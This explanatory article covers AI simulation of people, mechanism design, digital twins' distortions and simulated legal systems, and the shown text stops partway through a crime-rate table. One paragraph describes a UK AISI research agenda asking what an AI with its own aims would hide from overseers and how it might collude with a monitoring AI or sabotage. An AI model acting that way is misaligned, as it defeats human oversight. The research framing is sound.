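# Using AI to Model Human Values and Governance: Simulation, Game Theory and Mechanism Design

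## What it means to model values and institutions with AI

Researchers use artificial intelligence to study, and sometimes design, the rules by which people live together. Some build simulated populations of voters, taxpayers or drivers and test a policy on them before a government applies it to the public. Others train a program to search for a tax schedule, an auction or a voting procedure that produces a desired result. Still others try to write down what people care about in a form a machine can use, so that automated systems, and the institutions that rely on them, act on it. The work draws on economics, game theory, political philosophy and computer science. Much of the vocabulary comes from economics, where a mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's choices or reports into an outcome, and the planner is whoever sets those rules, human or machine.

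"Model" covers three tasks here that are often confused. Prediction means working out how people will respond to a rule. Design means finding the rule that best serves a stated aim. Embedding means building a judgment about what matters, and for whom, into a system that then applies it. Each task needs different evidence. A prediction can be tested against what people did. A design needs a prediction and an aim, and then a trial with real people living under the new rule. Measurement alone can't justify an embedded judgment, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the judgment, and whoever makes it needs some right to do so on their behalf.

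### One rule, three tasks

On 5 January 2025 New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street during the day, and $2.25 at night. The forecasts behind this congestion charge came from transport models, not AI, but the authorities published them before the launch and published measurements afterwards, so readers can examine each task.

To predict the effect of a toll, a modeller needs to know how drivers weigh money against time, what other ways of travelling they have, and how many would have come anyway. The *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2* (2024), by New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) and its partners, forecast that the $9 toll would cut daily vehicle entries by 13.4 per cent and driving inside the zone by 6.4 per cent, and would raise about $0.5 billion a year. A year after the launch, the MTA's *Congestion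 Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) put the fall in entries at 11 per cent and the fall in driving at 7.1 per cent, with $468 million raised by the end of October. The forecast was respectable, but the two entry figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the later count includes vehicles that stayed on riverside highways where no toll applies. The reported reduction is also relative to an estimate of how many vehicles would have entered without the toll, which analysts made by adjusting October counts from 2022 and 2023 month by month.

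The modelling was less accurate for individual intersections. The original environmental assessment flagged four of 102 intersections as places where the toll might lengthen delays. A later run, for a $15 toll, left only East 125th Street and Second Avenue on the list. After the launch, the only problem the MTA found was at East 36th Street and Second Avenue, which the later run had cleared. The toll in force was $9, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that a model can predict the total correctly and still miss where delays will occur.

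Finding out what a rule has done also takes modelling. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the toll's first anniversary, cites a Cornell University study that found 22 per cent less fine-particle pollution in the zone. The MTA's own evaluation found no significant change around the region. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), which controls for a wide range of other influences, found that pollution inside the zone in 2025 was the same as in 2024 or slightly lower.

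Design begins with an aim. The sponsors of New York's toll wanted at least 5 per cent less driving in the zone, at least 10 per cent fewer vehicles entering it, and enough revenue to finance $15 billion of transit works. A designer must also plan for people who try to avoid the rule. Modellers expected some drivers to go north on the untolled FDR Drive, leave it at East Houston Street and double back south, so the authorities tolled that route. Other drivers changed when they travelled. On weekdays, traffic rose only between 4 and 5 a.m., just before the daytime rate begins.

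The forecasts favoured a higher price on all the numerical aims. At $15 the MTA expected 17.3 per cent fewer entries, 8.9 per cent less driving and $0.9 billion a year, and the toll authority's board had adopted that price in March 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the scheme before it started and brought it back at $9, rising to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. In Mass Transit's *Congestion pricing to be implemented in New York City starting January 2025*, she said the higher toll was "just too high in this economic climate". The price changed because the governor gave drivers' budgets a weight that the design criteria did not, rather than because a forecast had failed. Both prices met the traffic targets, so those targets could not decide between them.

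Values are embedded in the toll's billing rules. Qualifying emergency vehicles and vehicles carrying people with disabilities pay nothing. Drivers in the low-income plan pay half price, but only from their eleventh daytime trip in a month. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a ride and Uber passengers $1.50. Each rule is a decision about who owes what, and the tolling system applies these rules to hundreds of thousands of vehicles a day. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that a federal appeals court rejected two suburban counties' claim that the toll was discriminatory. The Trump administration's separate attempt to end the toll was still before the same court when Streetsblog New York City's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) appeared. Judges can decide whether the toll is lawful, but neither their rulings nor an 11 per cent fall in traffic can settle whether a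 low-paid nurse who drives in nine times a month should pay full price.

### The tools

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents follow individual rules while the researcher observes the collective result. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic example in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Counters of two kinds, each representing a household, sit on a checkerboard with some empty squares. A household stays put if at least, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to an empty square that meets this condition. Each move changes both the old neighbourhood and the new one, which may push other households below their threshold and make them move too. The board tends to end in large uniform blocks, although no household requires a uniform neighbourhood. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI methods for designing social and economic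 rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write that such models let theorists work without deriving exact solutions and include agents who reason imperfectly. But somebody must write the rules by hand, and Schelling's model cannot establish whether real families move for the reason his rule assumes.

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts) that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Since the text includes many kinds of people describing their opinions and choices, the model can write in the manner of any of them. A researcher interested in the toll might write a persona, such as a 52-year-old electrician from Queens who carries his tools in a van, add the price schedule, and ask whether he would still drive into Manhattan. The researcher might repeat this with a thousand personas and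 count the answers. When a persona is based on data about one real individual, researchers call the result a digital twin. Such agents are attractive because nobody has to write behavioural rules for them, but the rules they do follow are hard to inspect. Even if an answer sounds like an electrician's, only a comparison with real people can show whether electricians would act that way.

In reinforcement learning, a program observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy. A toll planner trained this way would set a price, observe how simulated drivers respond, receive a score for clear roads and revenue, and repeat this many thousands of times. Anything absent from the score, such as the household budgets that worried the governor,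 has no effect on what the program learns. The drivers learn too, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that if planner and players adapt at similar speeds, the planner's rule always suits the players' past behaviour and the training may never settle. One remedy is to let the players adapt quickly to a fixed rule in an inner loop while the planner revises the rule slowly in an outer loop.

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Suppose two players have 10 coins each, and each can either put all of them into a common pool or keep them all. The pool grows by half, and the players then split it equally, regardless of who contributed.

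| | B contributes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | A 15, B 15 | A 7.5, B 17.5 |
| A keeps | A 17.5, B 7.5 | A 10, B 10 |

Each contributed coin becomes 1.5 coins, but the two players split the pool equally, so only 0.75 comes back to the giver. Each player therefore does better by keeping their 10 coins, ending with 17.5 rather than 15 if the other contributes, and 10 rather than 7.5 if the other doesn't. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Here the only equilibrium is for both to keep their coins, though both would be better off if both contributed. If players instead draw from the pool in proportion to what they put in, each contributed coin returns 1.5 to its giver. Contributing is then the better choice whatever the other player does, and the equilibrium moves to 15 coins each, even though the players are as selfish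 as before and only the mechanism has changed. Tacchetti and colleagues report similar behavior among real players in larger groups over repeated rounds. When players start with equal sums, contributions collapse under the equal split and climb under the proportional one.

A social welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome by how well each person fares in it. Going from 10 coins each to 15 each leaves everyone better off, so nearly any such formula will give it a higher score. It is harder to compare 10 each with the outcome in the table where one player gets 17.5 and the other gets 7.5. If *u* is a player's coins and *W* is the score, then under *W* = *u*(A) + *u*(B) the unequal outcome wins by 25 to 20. Under *W* = min(*u*(A), *u*(B)), which counts only the worse-off player, the equal outcome wins by 10 to 7.5. If the formula multiplies the two amounts, the unequal outcome wins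 again, by about 131 to 100. Arithmetic doesn't determine which formula to use, but a program that searches for good rules needs one. The AI Economist, a program that learned tax schedules in a simulated economy, used total income multiplied by a measure of equality. Whoever picks the formula therefore embeds some values before the design work starts.

### Where the agenda came from and who pursues it

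Governments were simulating populations long before language models existed. In 1957 the American economist Guy Orcutt proposed modelling an economy as a collection of individual households and firms. Finance ministries still use descendants of his method, microsimulation, to work out who gains and loses from a tax change. The simplest microsimulations apply the new tax rules to a sample of household records and assume that households don't change their behaviour. Agent-based economics, which took up Schelling's approach, models how households react to the rules and to one another.

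The founders of mechanism design instead started with the outcome they wanted and looked for rules that would bring it about among people who keep their preferences private and may misreport them. Exact solutions are known only for some simple cases. Tacchetti and colleagues note that even an auction of two items between two bidders is still only partly solved. Researchers turned to machine learning because a neural network can search for a good rule when nobody can derive the best one.

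AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, reached the same theory from a different starting point. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2018 that giving an AI system its objective resembles writing an incomplete contract, since neither a contract nor a reward formula covers every circumstance. On this view, the AI system is a strategic party whose incentives may differ from those of the people it works for, and humans act as the planner.

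Using neural networks to search for rules is now called deep mechanism design. This work is done mainly at Google DeepMind, with collaborators at universities including Oxford, Harvard and Princeton. One result is a way of dividing a common fund that players in experiments preferred to the researchers' own alternatives. Tacchetti and colleagues, most of them DeepMind employees, write that the work is largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that its practitioners do not consider the mechanisms ready for real use. Universities do much of the social simulation with language models. In 2023, Joon Sung Park's group at Stanford University populated a small virtual town with 25 language-model characters, and it later simulated real people whom it had interviewed.

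In a working draft on "thick" models of human values, lead authors Edelman and Tan object to a premise that most of this work inherits from game theory, mechanism design and welfare economics. They argue that these fields treat a person as a fixed set of preferences and leave out the norms and values that she shares with others and that shaped those preferences. Their example is social media, where platforms built to serve what users click on have fostered something like addiction. They would either add information about norms and values to the existing formulas or rebuild the theory from scratch, and they expect language models to help by interviewing large numbers of people. They acknowledge that the older theories became established partly because they are compact and mathematically powerful, and that a designer who abandons them also loses the formal standards for justifying a new mechanism.

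The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants economists to study AI systems as strategic actors. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI asks what an AI system with its own aims would choose to reveal to its overseers, and how to stop it from colluding with another AI that monitors it. A third question concerns contracts. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that when an employer does not know everything an agent could do, the best contract simply pays the agent a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. AISI does not want to assume this about an AI system, so it asks what the best arrangement would be without that assumption.

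## Simulated people and how closely they match real ones

Simulated people are attractive largely because they are cheap. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* cites a study in which exploratory research with AI surrogates cost $2,125, compared with an estimated $375,000 for human participants. The saving matters only if the simulated answers resemble real ones, so several research groups have asked people and their simulated counterparts the same questions.

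### Building a simulated respondent

Simulating people starts with data about them, which can be a few census facts or a whole life story. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly mirrored the country in age, gender, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and adding its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

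The researchers then use the data to build an agent. Usually they leave the language model unchanged and put the data in the prompt. Park and colleagues, for example, inserted a participant's entire transcript and told the model to imitate that person. The alternative is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match recorded human answers. Either way, they ask the agent a question the human answered, with the same wording and answer options, and compare the two answers.

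The comparison is a fair test only if the agent's data doesn't already contain the answer. In a later version of their paper, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews explicitly contain the answer to about one test question in ten and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, when a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor.

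Agents differ mainly in whose data goes into them. A demographic persona contains facts such as age, race and party, so the same agent represents everyone who fits the description. A digital twin draws on one person's long interview or hundreds of survey answers. Other models, such as Centaur, a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama, learn from the recorded choices of thousands of people in behavioural experiments. They represent nobody in particular, although a researcher can later add one person's data to the prompt. Training on recorded choices is a form of behavioural cloning, which researchers also use to make simulated players for testing redistribution rules.

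### What the 85 per cent measures

Park and colleagues' best-known result is that their agents predicted participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The test used 177 questions, with fewer than four answer options on average, from the General Social Survey, a long-established American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The agents chose the participant's own answer 68.85 per cent of the time, while the participants repeated their first answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives 0.85.

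The division makes sense because no agent can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't give twice. But the result is easily mistaken for the share of answers that the agents got right. They got about three in ten answers wrong, compared with about seven in ten for random guessing. Agents that received only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added 0.14.

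The interviews helped less with behaviour. Participants also played five economic games for real money, and the interview agents' average error in predicting their choices was no smaller than that of the demographic agents. In five social science experiments, the interview agents showed the same four statistically significant effects as the human participants, and the effect sizes correlated at 0.98. That correlation measures the pattern across the five experiments, so individual effect sizes could still differ greatly. In one experiment, the treatment moved people by 0.33 standard deviations and the agents by 2.97.

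The later version, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeats the tests with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from 2026. The interview agents matched 69.4 per cent of survey answers, hardly more than before. Adding the same person's survey responses to the prompt raised this by about three percentage points. In the economic games, no prompted agent predicted people's choices more accurately than a forecast of the average choice for everyone. The game result is more worrying for anyone designing a toll or a tax, because they need to know what people do when money is at stake.

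### Predicting first moves in new games

Agents can predict strategic choices better when researchers build a theory of behaviour into them. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) started from a few "seed" games that already had human data. In the main game, two players each request an amount between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other earns a bonus. Someone who ignores the opponent asks for 20. Someone who expects the opponent to do that asks for 19, someone who thinks one step further asks for 18, and so on.

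Manning and Horton wrote prompts describing these different depths of reasoning and ran OpenAI's GPT-4o under each. They then searched for the mixture of prompts whose answers best matched the original experiment, which had fewer than 200 human observations, and checked that mixture on variants of the game they had not used for tuning. This check was important because a prompt can fit one game for no good reason, and the problem only shows when the prompt is tested on a different game. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types, for example, sometimes matched the human answers in one variant but failed on others.

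For the main test, the two economists defined a population of 883,320 new games by combining options such as the range of choices allowed, the size of the bonus and how players receive money. Some of the games reward cooperation, while in others one player's gain is the other's loss. The economists drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each. The agents, which had been finished months before the games existed, beat every rival forecast. In the average game, the agents gave the moves people actually made 1.38 times the probability that equilibrium theory did, 1.48 times that of a standard model of players who reason to different depths, and 1.54 times that of GPT-4o without the special prompts. At the first ratio, if equilibrium theory gives a move a 20 per cent chance, the agents would give it about 28 per cent.

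Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the result holds for the whole population of 883,320, and few if any of those games can have been in GPT-4o's training text. It is not evidence about situations outside that family, and it covers only people's first attempt at an unfamiliar game. Economists often defend equilibrium as a prediction of where behaviour settles after people gain experience, so one would expect the theory to do badly on first attempts. Commuters who face a toll every morning soon gain that experience. Both economists have a financial interest in the company Expected Parrot, and Horton advises Anthropic, the maker of Claude, but they registered the experiments in advance, which limits how far an interest in the outcome could have shaped the analysis.

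### Digital twins as funhouse mirrors

The broadest test of digital twins had much less favourable results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies on topics such as sharing misinformation, online privacy and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 took part. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's earlier answers, then answered the same questions. The researchers preregistered the studies, 164 outcomes and the main performance measures.

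The accuracy score is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the human's, divided by the range of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that misses by one point scores 0.833. The correlation shows whether people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
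| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to a demographic persona raised its accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance, but did more to improve the correlation between simulated and real answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by an average of one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. The correlation is still weak, at about 0.2, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

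Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations partly because they calculated them across many questions for each person, so an agent can score higher by predicting which answers are generally popular. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which is the relevant test for predicting who will support a policy.

Science Advances has published the work, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, Science News, 3 September 2026) covers a new study with the same conclusion about digital twins. It is very probably the same study, in which case the article is not independent confirmation.

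Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. This analysis was exploratory, but two later projects bear on it. One is Park and colleagues' revised paper. In the other, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built a twin for each of thousands of people who had answered its surveys in early 2026.

The first distortion is that twins are not individual enough. Their answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people the twins represented (0.252). Richer data can reverse the second result. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both an interview and survey responses, the agent agreed with its person on 73 per cent of answers and with a generic agent on 64 per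 cent, but the spread of answers was still 13 per cent too narrow.

The twins' answers were also stereotyped. Those of the full twins were closer to the answers of demographic personas (a gap of 0.132) than to any others, so adding hundreds of personal answers moved a twin only a little from what we would expect from age, race and party. Park and colleagues' richest agents did better here too, but only slightly, agreeing with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the stereotype.

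A third problem is that accuracy varies between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were better at matching people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that Pew's twins made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Some of the variation may arise because some groups are less consistent when they answer the same questions again. In Park and colleagues' data, the accuracy gaps by education and income shrank with richer information until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

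The fourth distortion is ideological. Peng and colleagues' twins expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for health care and more support for regulating hidden fees than the people they represented. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found online targeting less intrusive. A government that tested a hiring-algorithm policy on these twins would underestimate the opposition. The evidence on party politics conflicts. DAPLab, a Columbia University group that includes some of the same researchers, reports that richer persona descriptions push simulated answers in a progressive direction, whereas Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in agents given interviews and survey responses. The two groups used different models and descriptions, so both findings may be right, and users would have to check each simulation for a lean.

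Finally, twins are too rational and too well informed. Peng and colleagues' twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and did not reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option to a menu makes a similar but better one more popular. They showed no preference for default options in a newly designed study. They showed a strong one in a classic study, probably because the published result was in the model's training text. Tests based on well-known experiments can therefore make twins look more human than they are.

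Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found the same excess of knowledge. In its results, 98 per cent of the twins knew that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, against 52 per cent of US adults. Human respondents chose "not sure" on 16 per cent of the opinion questions that offered it and the twins on 4 per cent, although Pew's instructions said that not knowing was realistic. Of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, excess knowledge was the only one that richer personal data did not reduce at all.

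Other models did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur, and a GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the original dataset. Ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off gave the best overall result, a correlation of only 0.232. Part of the difficulty lies in the data. The researchers also trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same personal information plus real answers to the question being tested. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched a conventional model trained on about 180 people, a respectable result for a method that needs no new human answers.

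### Why matching averages is not enough

Suppose a city asks 100 drivers how likely they are, from 1 to 5, to switch to the subway under a new toll, and that those who answer 4 or 5 switch while the rest keep driving. In one population, 50 drivers answer 1 and 50 answer 5. In another, all 100 answer 3. Both populations average 3, but half of the first switches and nobody in the second does. If the first population were real and a simulation produced the second, the simulation would pass a test on averages but miss all 50 drivers who switch.

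Votes and compliance usually have two possible outcomes. A ballot records which side of a line a voter falls on but not how far from it, and a taxpayer either files the return or doesn't. Simulated twins' answers tend to bunch together, so the error depends on where the line is. One question in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) asked how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes President Trump.

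| Answer | US adults (%) | Twins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very well | 16 | 5 |
| Fairly well | 22 | 48 |
| Not too well | 21 | 44 |
| Not at all well | 40 | 3 |

If the answers are divided at the middle of the scale, a minority becomes a majority, with 53 per cent of the twins saying that the phrase fits at least fairly well, compared with 38 per cent of real adults. If they are divided between outright rejection and all other answers, 3 per cent of the twins reject the phrase, compared with 40 per cent of adults. Twins can also bunch at one end. When asked who benefits more from trade between the United States and China, 98 per cent of them said China, 56 points more than among real adults.

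Getting the whole distribution right still may not be enough, because a simulation could produce fifty 1s and fifty 5s but assign them to the wrong drivers. The city would then forecast total traffic correctly without knowing which districts need more trains. Conversely, Park and colleagues warn that agents can predict most individuals well and still make the population look too uniform. A simulation therefore needs testing at the level where people will use it, whether that is a total, a group or a person.

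The results are better for groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records and is small enough to run on a laptop. Its error is measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the real one. By this measure, the two populations of drivers above would be as far apart as possible. The error was 4.5 per cent on questions that the developers had held back from surveys whose other questions the system had seen. Using the national figure for everyone would have given 5.6 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from groups within a country answering alike. The system got the direction of the differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time. On entirely new questions, its error was 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with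 a few examples in its prompt.

### Larger simulations and shared bias

Investors are funding simulated people while these questions remain unsettled. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a start-up that builds on Park and colleagues' interview agents, has raised $100 million, and that some companies selling synthetic data are valued at around $1 billion. Academic and non-profit simulations have also grown. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes twins for about 15,000 completed questionnaires from three surveys. For one of the surveys, Pew used only 6,700 of the 8,512 respondents because Claude Opus 4.6 was expensive to run.

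More agents make a simulation more precise without necessarily making it more accurate. Suppose that each agent's answer equals the true human average plus an error *b* that all the agents share, plus an individual error that varies independently with variance *s*². If a researcher averages the answers of *n* agents, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Going from a thousand simulated agents to a million makes the second term, the individual errors, almost disappear, but doesn't change the first term, the shared error. The larger simulation may mislead people more, because a margin of error calculated from a million answers looks tiny.

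The shared error is large. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations. By the researchers' calculation, the twins estimate the human average about as accurately as a random sample of ten people. Interviewing more people would improve that estimate, but adding more twins from the same model would hardly help.

Agents share errors because the same language model generates all their answers. Developers have usually trained that model further to be a helpful assistant, which appears to cause some of the errors. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a study by Binz and colleagues that used records from about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. The researchers compared models trained only to predict text with assistant versions of the same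 models. In nearly every comparison the text predictor predicted people's behaviour better, and models trained for step-by-step reasoning had lost the most accuracy. Text predictors improved from one generation to the next, but their assistant versions fell further behind them, so a more capable chatbot does not necessarily simulate the public better.

Combining different models might cancel some of the errors, since they don't all fail in the same places. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which twins based on GPT-5.1 and on Claude Opus 4.6 came within five points of the human result, and the two lists differ. But nobody can tell in advance which model to trust on which question. Intuition is a poor substitute for testing. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five experiments. The range of the experts'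 predictions included the real effect on humans in all five experiments but missed the effect on twins in three.

Election results can test simulated respondents against outcomes that no model can have seen in its training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races with the results. On a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this outcome. Averaging polls of real people still left a sizeable error. If pollsters have all missed the same kind of voter, more interviews of the same kind won't help, but pollsters can change whom they reach and how they weight the answers. Someone working with simulated respondents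 first has to find the shared error by asking real people some of the same questions.

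## Simulated laws, courts and legislatures

Simulated people are of little use for testing a law unless the simulation also includes the law's four parts. The text is the wording of the rule. The incentives are what each person stands to gain or lose by obeying or breaking it, including the risk of getting caught. The procedure determines who may bring a case, who decides it, in what order and who pays. Interpretation is how officials decide whether the wording covers a particular case. For New York's toll, these parts are the price list, the charge that makes some trips not worth taking, the billing system, and the decisions about which vehicles qualify for an exemption. It is easy to overlook a missing part because the simulation will still run and produce numbers.

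### No vehicles in the park

A famous example from H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) shows why text and incentives are not enough. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle those cases, because it can only show what follows once somebody has classified a toy car as a vehicle. Somebody has to decide how to classify them and take responsibility for the consequences.

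Suppose a programmer simulates this park, with Hart's rule as the text and a $50 fine that the warden always collects. A family arrives with a child's pedal car. The program includes the full text and incentives, but it cannot determine whether the family owes the fine. Adding a procedure helps a little, because a warden who turns the family away at the gate has a different effect from a magistrate who hears the case a month later. But the procedure only establishes who decides, and the programmer must still specify how that person interprets "vehicle". Interpretation also changes the incentives, because families who learn how wardens read the word will change what they bring.

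The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart's approach relied too heavily on the meaning of single words. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) traces their dispute over a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Schauer explains that, for Fuller, nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If Hart is right, a programmer building a simulation can code the clear cases in advance and needs judgement only for the penumbra, whereas if Fuller is right, the program needs the rule's purpose in every case, including those that look clear.

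### Language models as interpreters

Some American judges already consult language models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of the contested terms "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl checked what counts as common knowledge by asking a model whether a dog comes to harm if its owner shuts it in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. If models read rules as people do, they could also interpret rules in a simulated court.

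The most encouraging evidence comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025), which gave people and models short stories in which a rule's text and purpose could conflict. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy disturbances. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the text of that rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse. Hart's park was another of the four settings. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also wrote matching stories that were not online when the models were trained. Text and purpose both influenced the judgments of the 115 people and all four models in this experiment. In the new stories, people gave the text slightly less weight, which the researchers had not expected, and every model did the same.

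Each model's ratings varied less than the ratings people gave. The standard deviation averaged 1.16 for people, compared with 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o, even though Nunes and colleagues had tuned each model's randomness to match the human spread as closely as possible. Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, at about 0.70, were not significantly different from people. Simulated judges that all run on one model would probably split less often than human judges, and split decisions are part of what makes the outcome of a real case uncertain.

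Other tests are less favourable. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) used 138 items adapted from real insurance contracts, with human judgments from earlier research, and concluded that training on huge quantities of text does not by itself prepare models for this work. The review *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the leading models agree with people to some extent and are less sensitive to a question's phrasing than smaller models, but can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no. The insurance and park results do not necessarily conflict, because a story that states a rule's purpose gives the model more information than a disputed word in a contract does.

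Models also tend to read rules narrowly or broadly even when nobody has told them to. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had language models judge whether conduct complied with written principles, sometimes with instructions to read them narrowly or broadly. Without instructions, most models leaned towards the broad reading, but this depended on the rule. Most models read a ban on offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly, and all of them read a duty to minimise existential risks to humanity broadly. Someone who simulates a court would therefore have to measure this tendency for each rule and each model.

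### Inside *Law in Silico*

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate a whole legal society, with language models playing the public, the courts and the legislature. In the large experiments, thousands of agents each made a single choice, while in the small ones a handful of agents interacted over several simulated months.

For the large experiments, a program draws each agent's characteristics in an order that preserves the links between them. It starts with age, sex and education. It then assigns drug use at rates that differ by sex and age, gang involvement at rates that differ by sex, and finally a job and an income that depends on education and sex. The agent's persona is a few sentences that state these facts.

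In the small experiments, each agent writes its own sentence describing what it does. A "game master", named after the referee in tabletop role-playing games, interprets the sentence, works out the consequences and updates the simulated world. The game master and the legal system's three modules are all language models. The judicial module decides whether an action broke the law, and can convict only under an existing law. The enforcement module sets the penalty. The legislative module reviews the lawsuits at regular intervals and can add, amend or repeal laws. The researchers can also make the system corrupt by giving each ruling a fixed chance of being reversed.

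This design covers text, incentives and procedure, but it deliberately restricts interpretation. Under its prompt, the judge must apply the written code mechanically, without using ethics or common sense, and must acquit unless the defendant explicitly violated a specific article. This can work because the starting laws are mostly numbers, such as a minimum hourly wage of 30 and overtime pay beyond 40 hours a week. Such a judge is more like executable legislation (law written as computer code) than a human court. Given Hart's park rule, it would still have to decide whether a pedal car is a vehicle, without most of what a human judge would use.

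### Do the simulated crime rates match?

For the main crime experiment, Wang and colleagues created 10,000 agents for each of four unnamed countries, two developed (A and B) and two developing (C and D). The agents faced one scene for each type of crime. In the theft scene, the agent craves luxury, sees an unaffordable Hermès bag in a shop window, and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the assault scene, a stranger in a bar spills beer over the agent, laughs and shoves him. The agent, already holding a bottle, can walk away, call security or hit the stranger on the head. A third scene involves an offer of money for sex, but there were no official rates to compare with the results.

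Wang and colleagues write that "simulated crime rates largely reflect real-world statistics". Their figures, given here as crimes per person, support this for some combinations of model, crime and country but contradict it for others.

| | Real rate | Qwen 2.5 | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, Country A | 0.0135 | 0.0116 | 0.0103 |
| Theft, Country B | 0.0157 | 0.0179 | 0.0159 |
| Theft, Country C | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
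| Theft, Country D | 0.0004 | 0.0028 | 0.0241 |
| Assault, Country A | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.1199 |
| Assault, Country B | 0.0017 | 0.0022 | 0.0713 |
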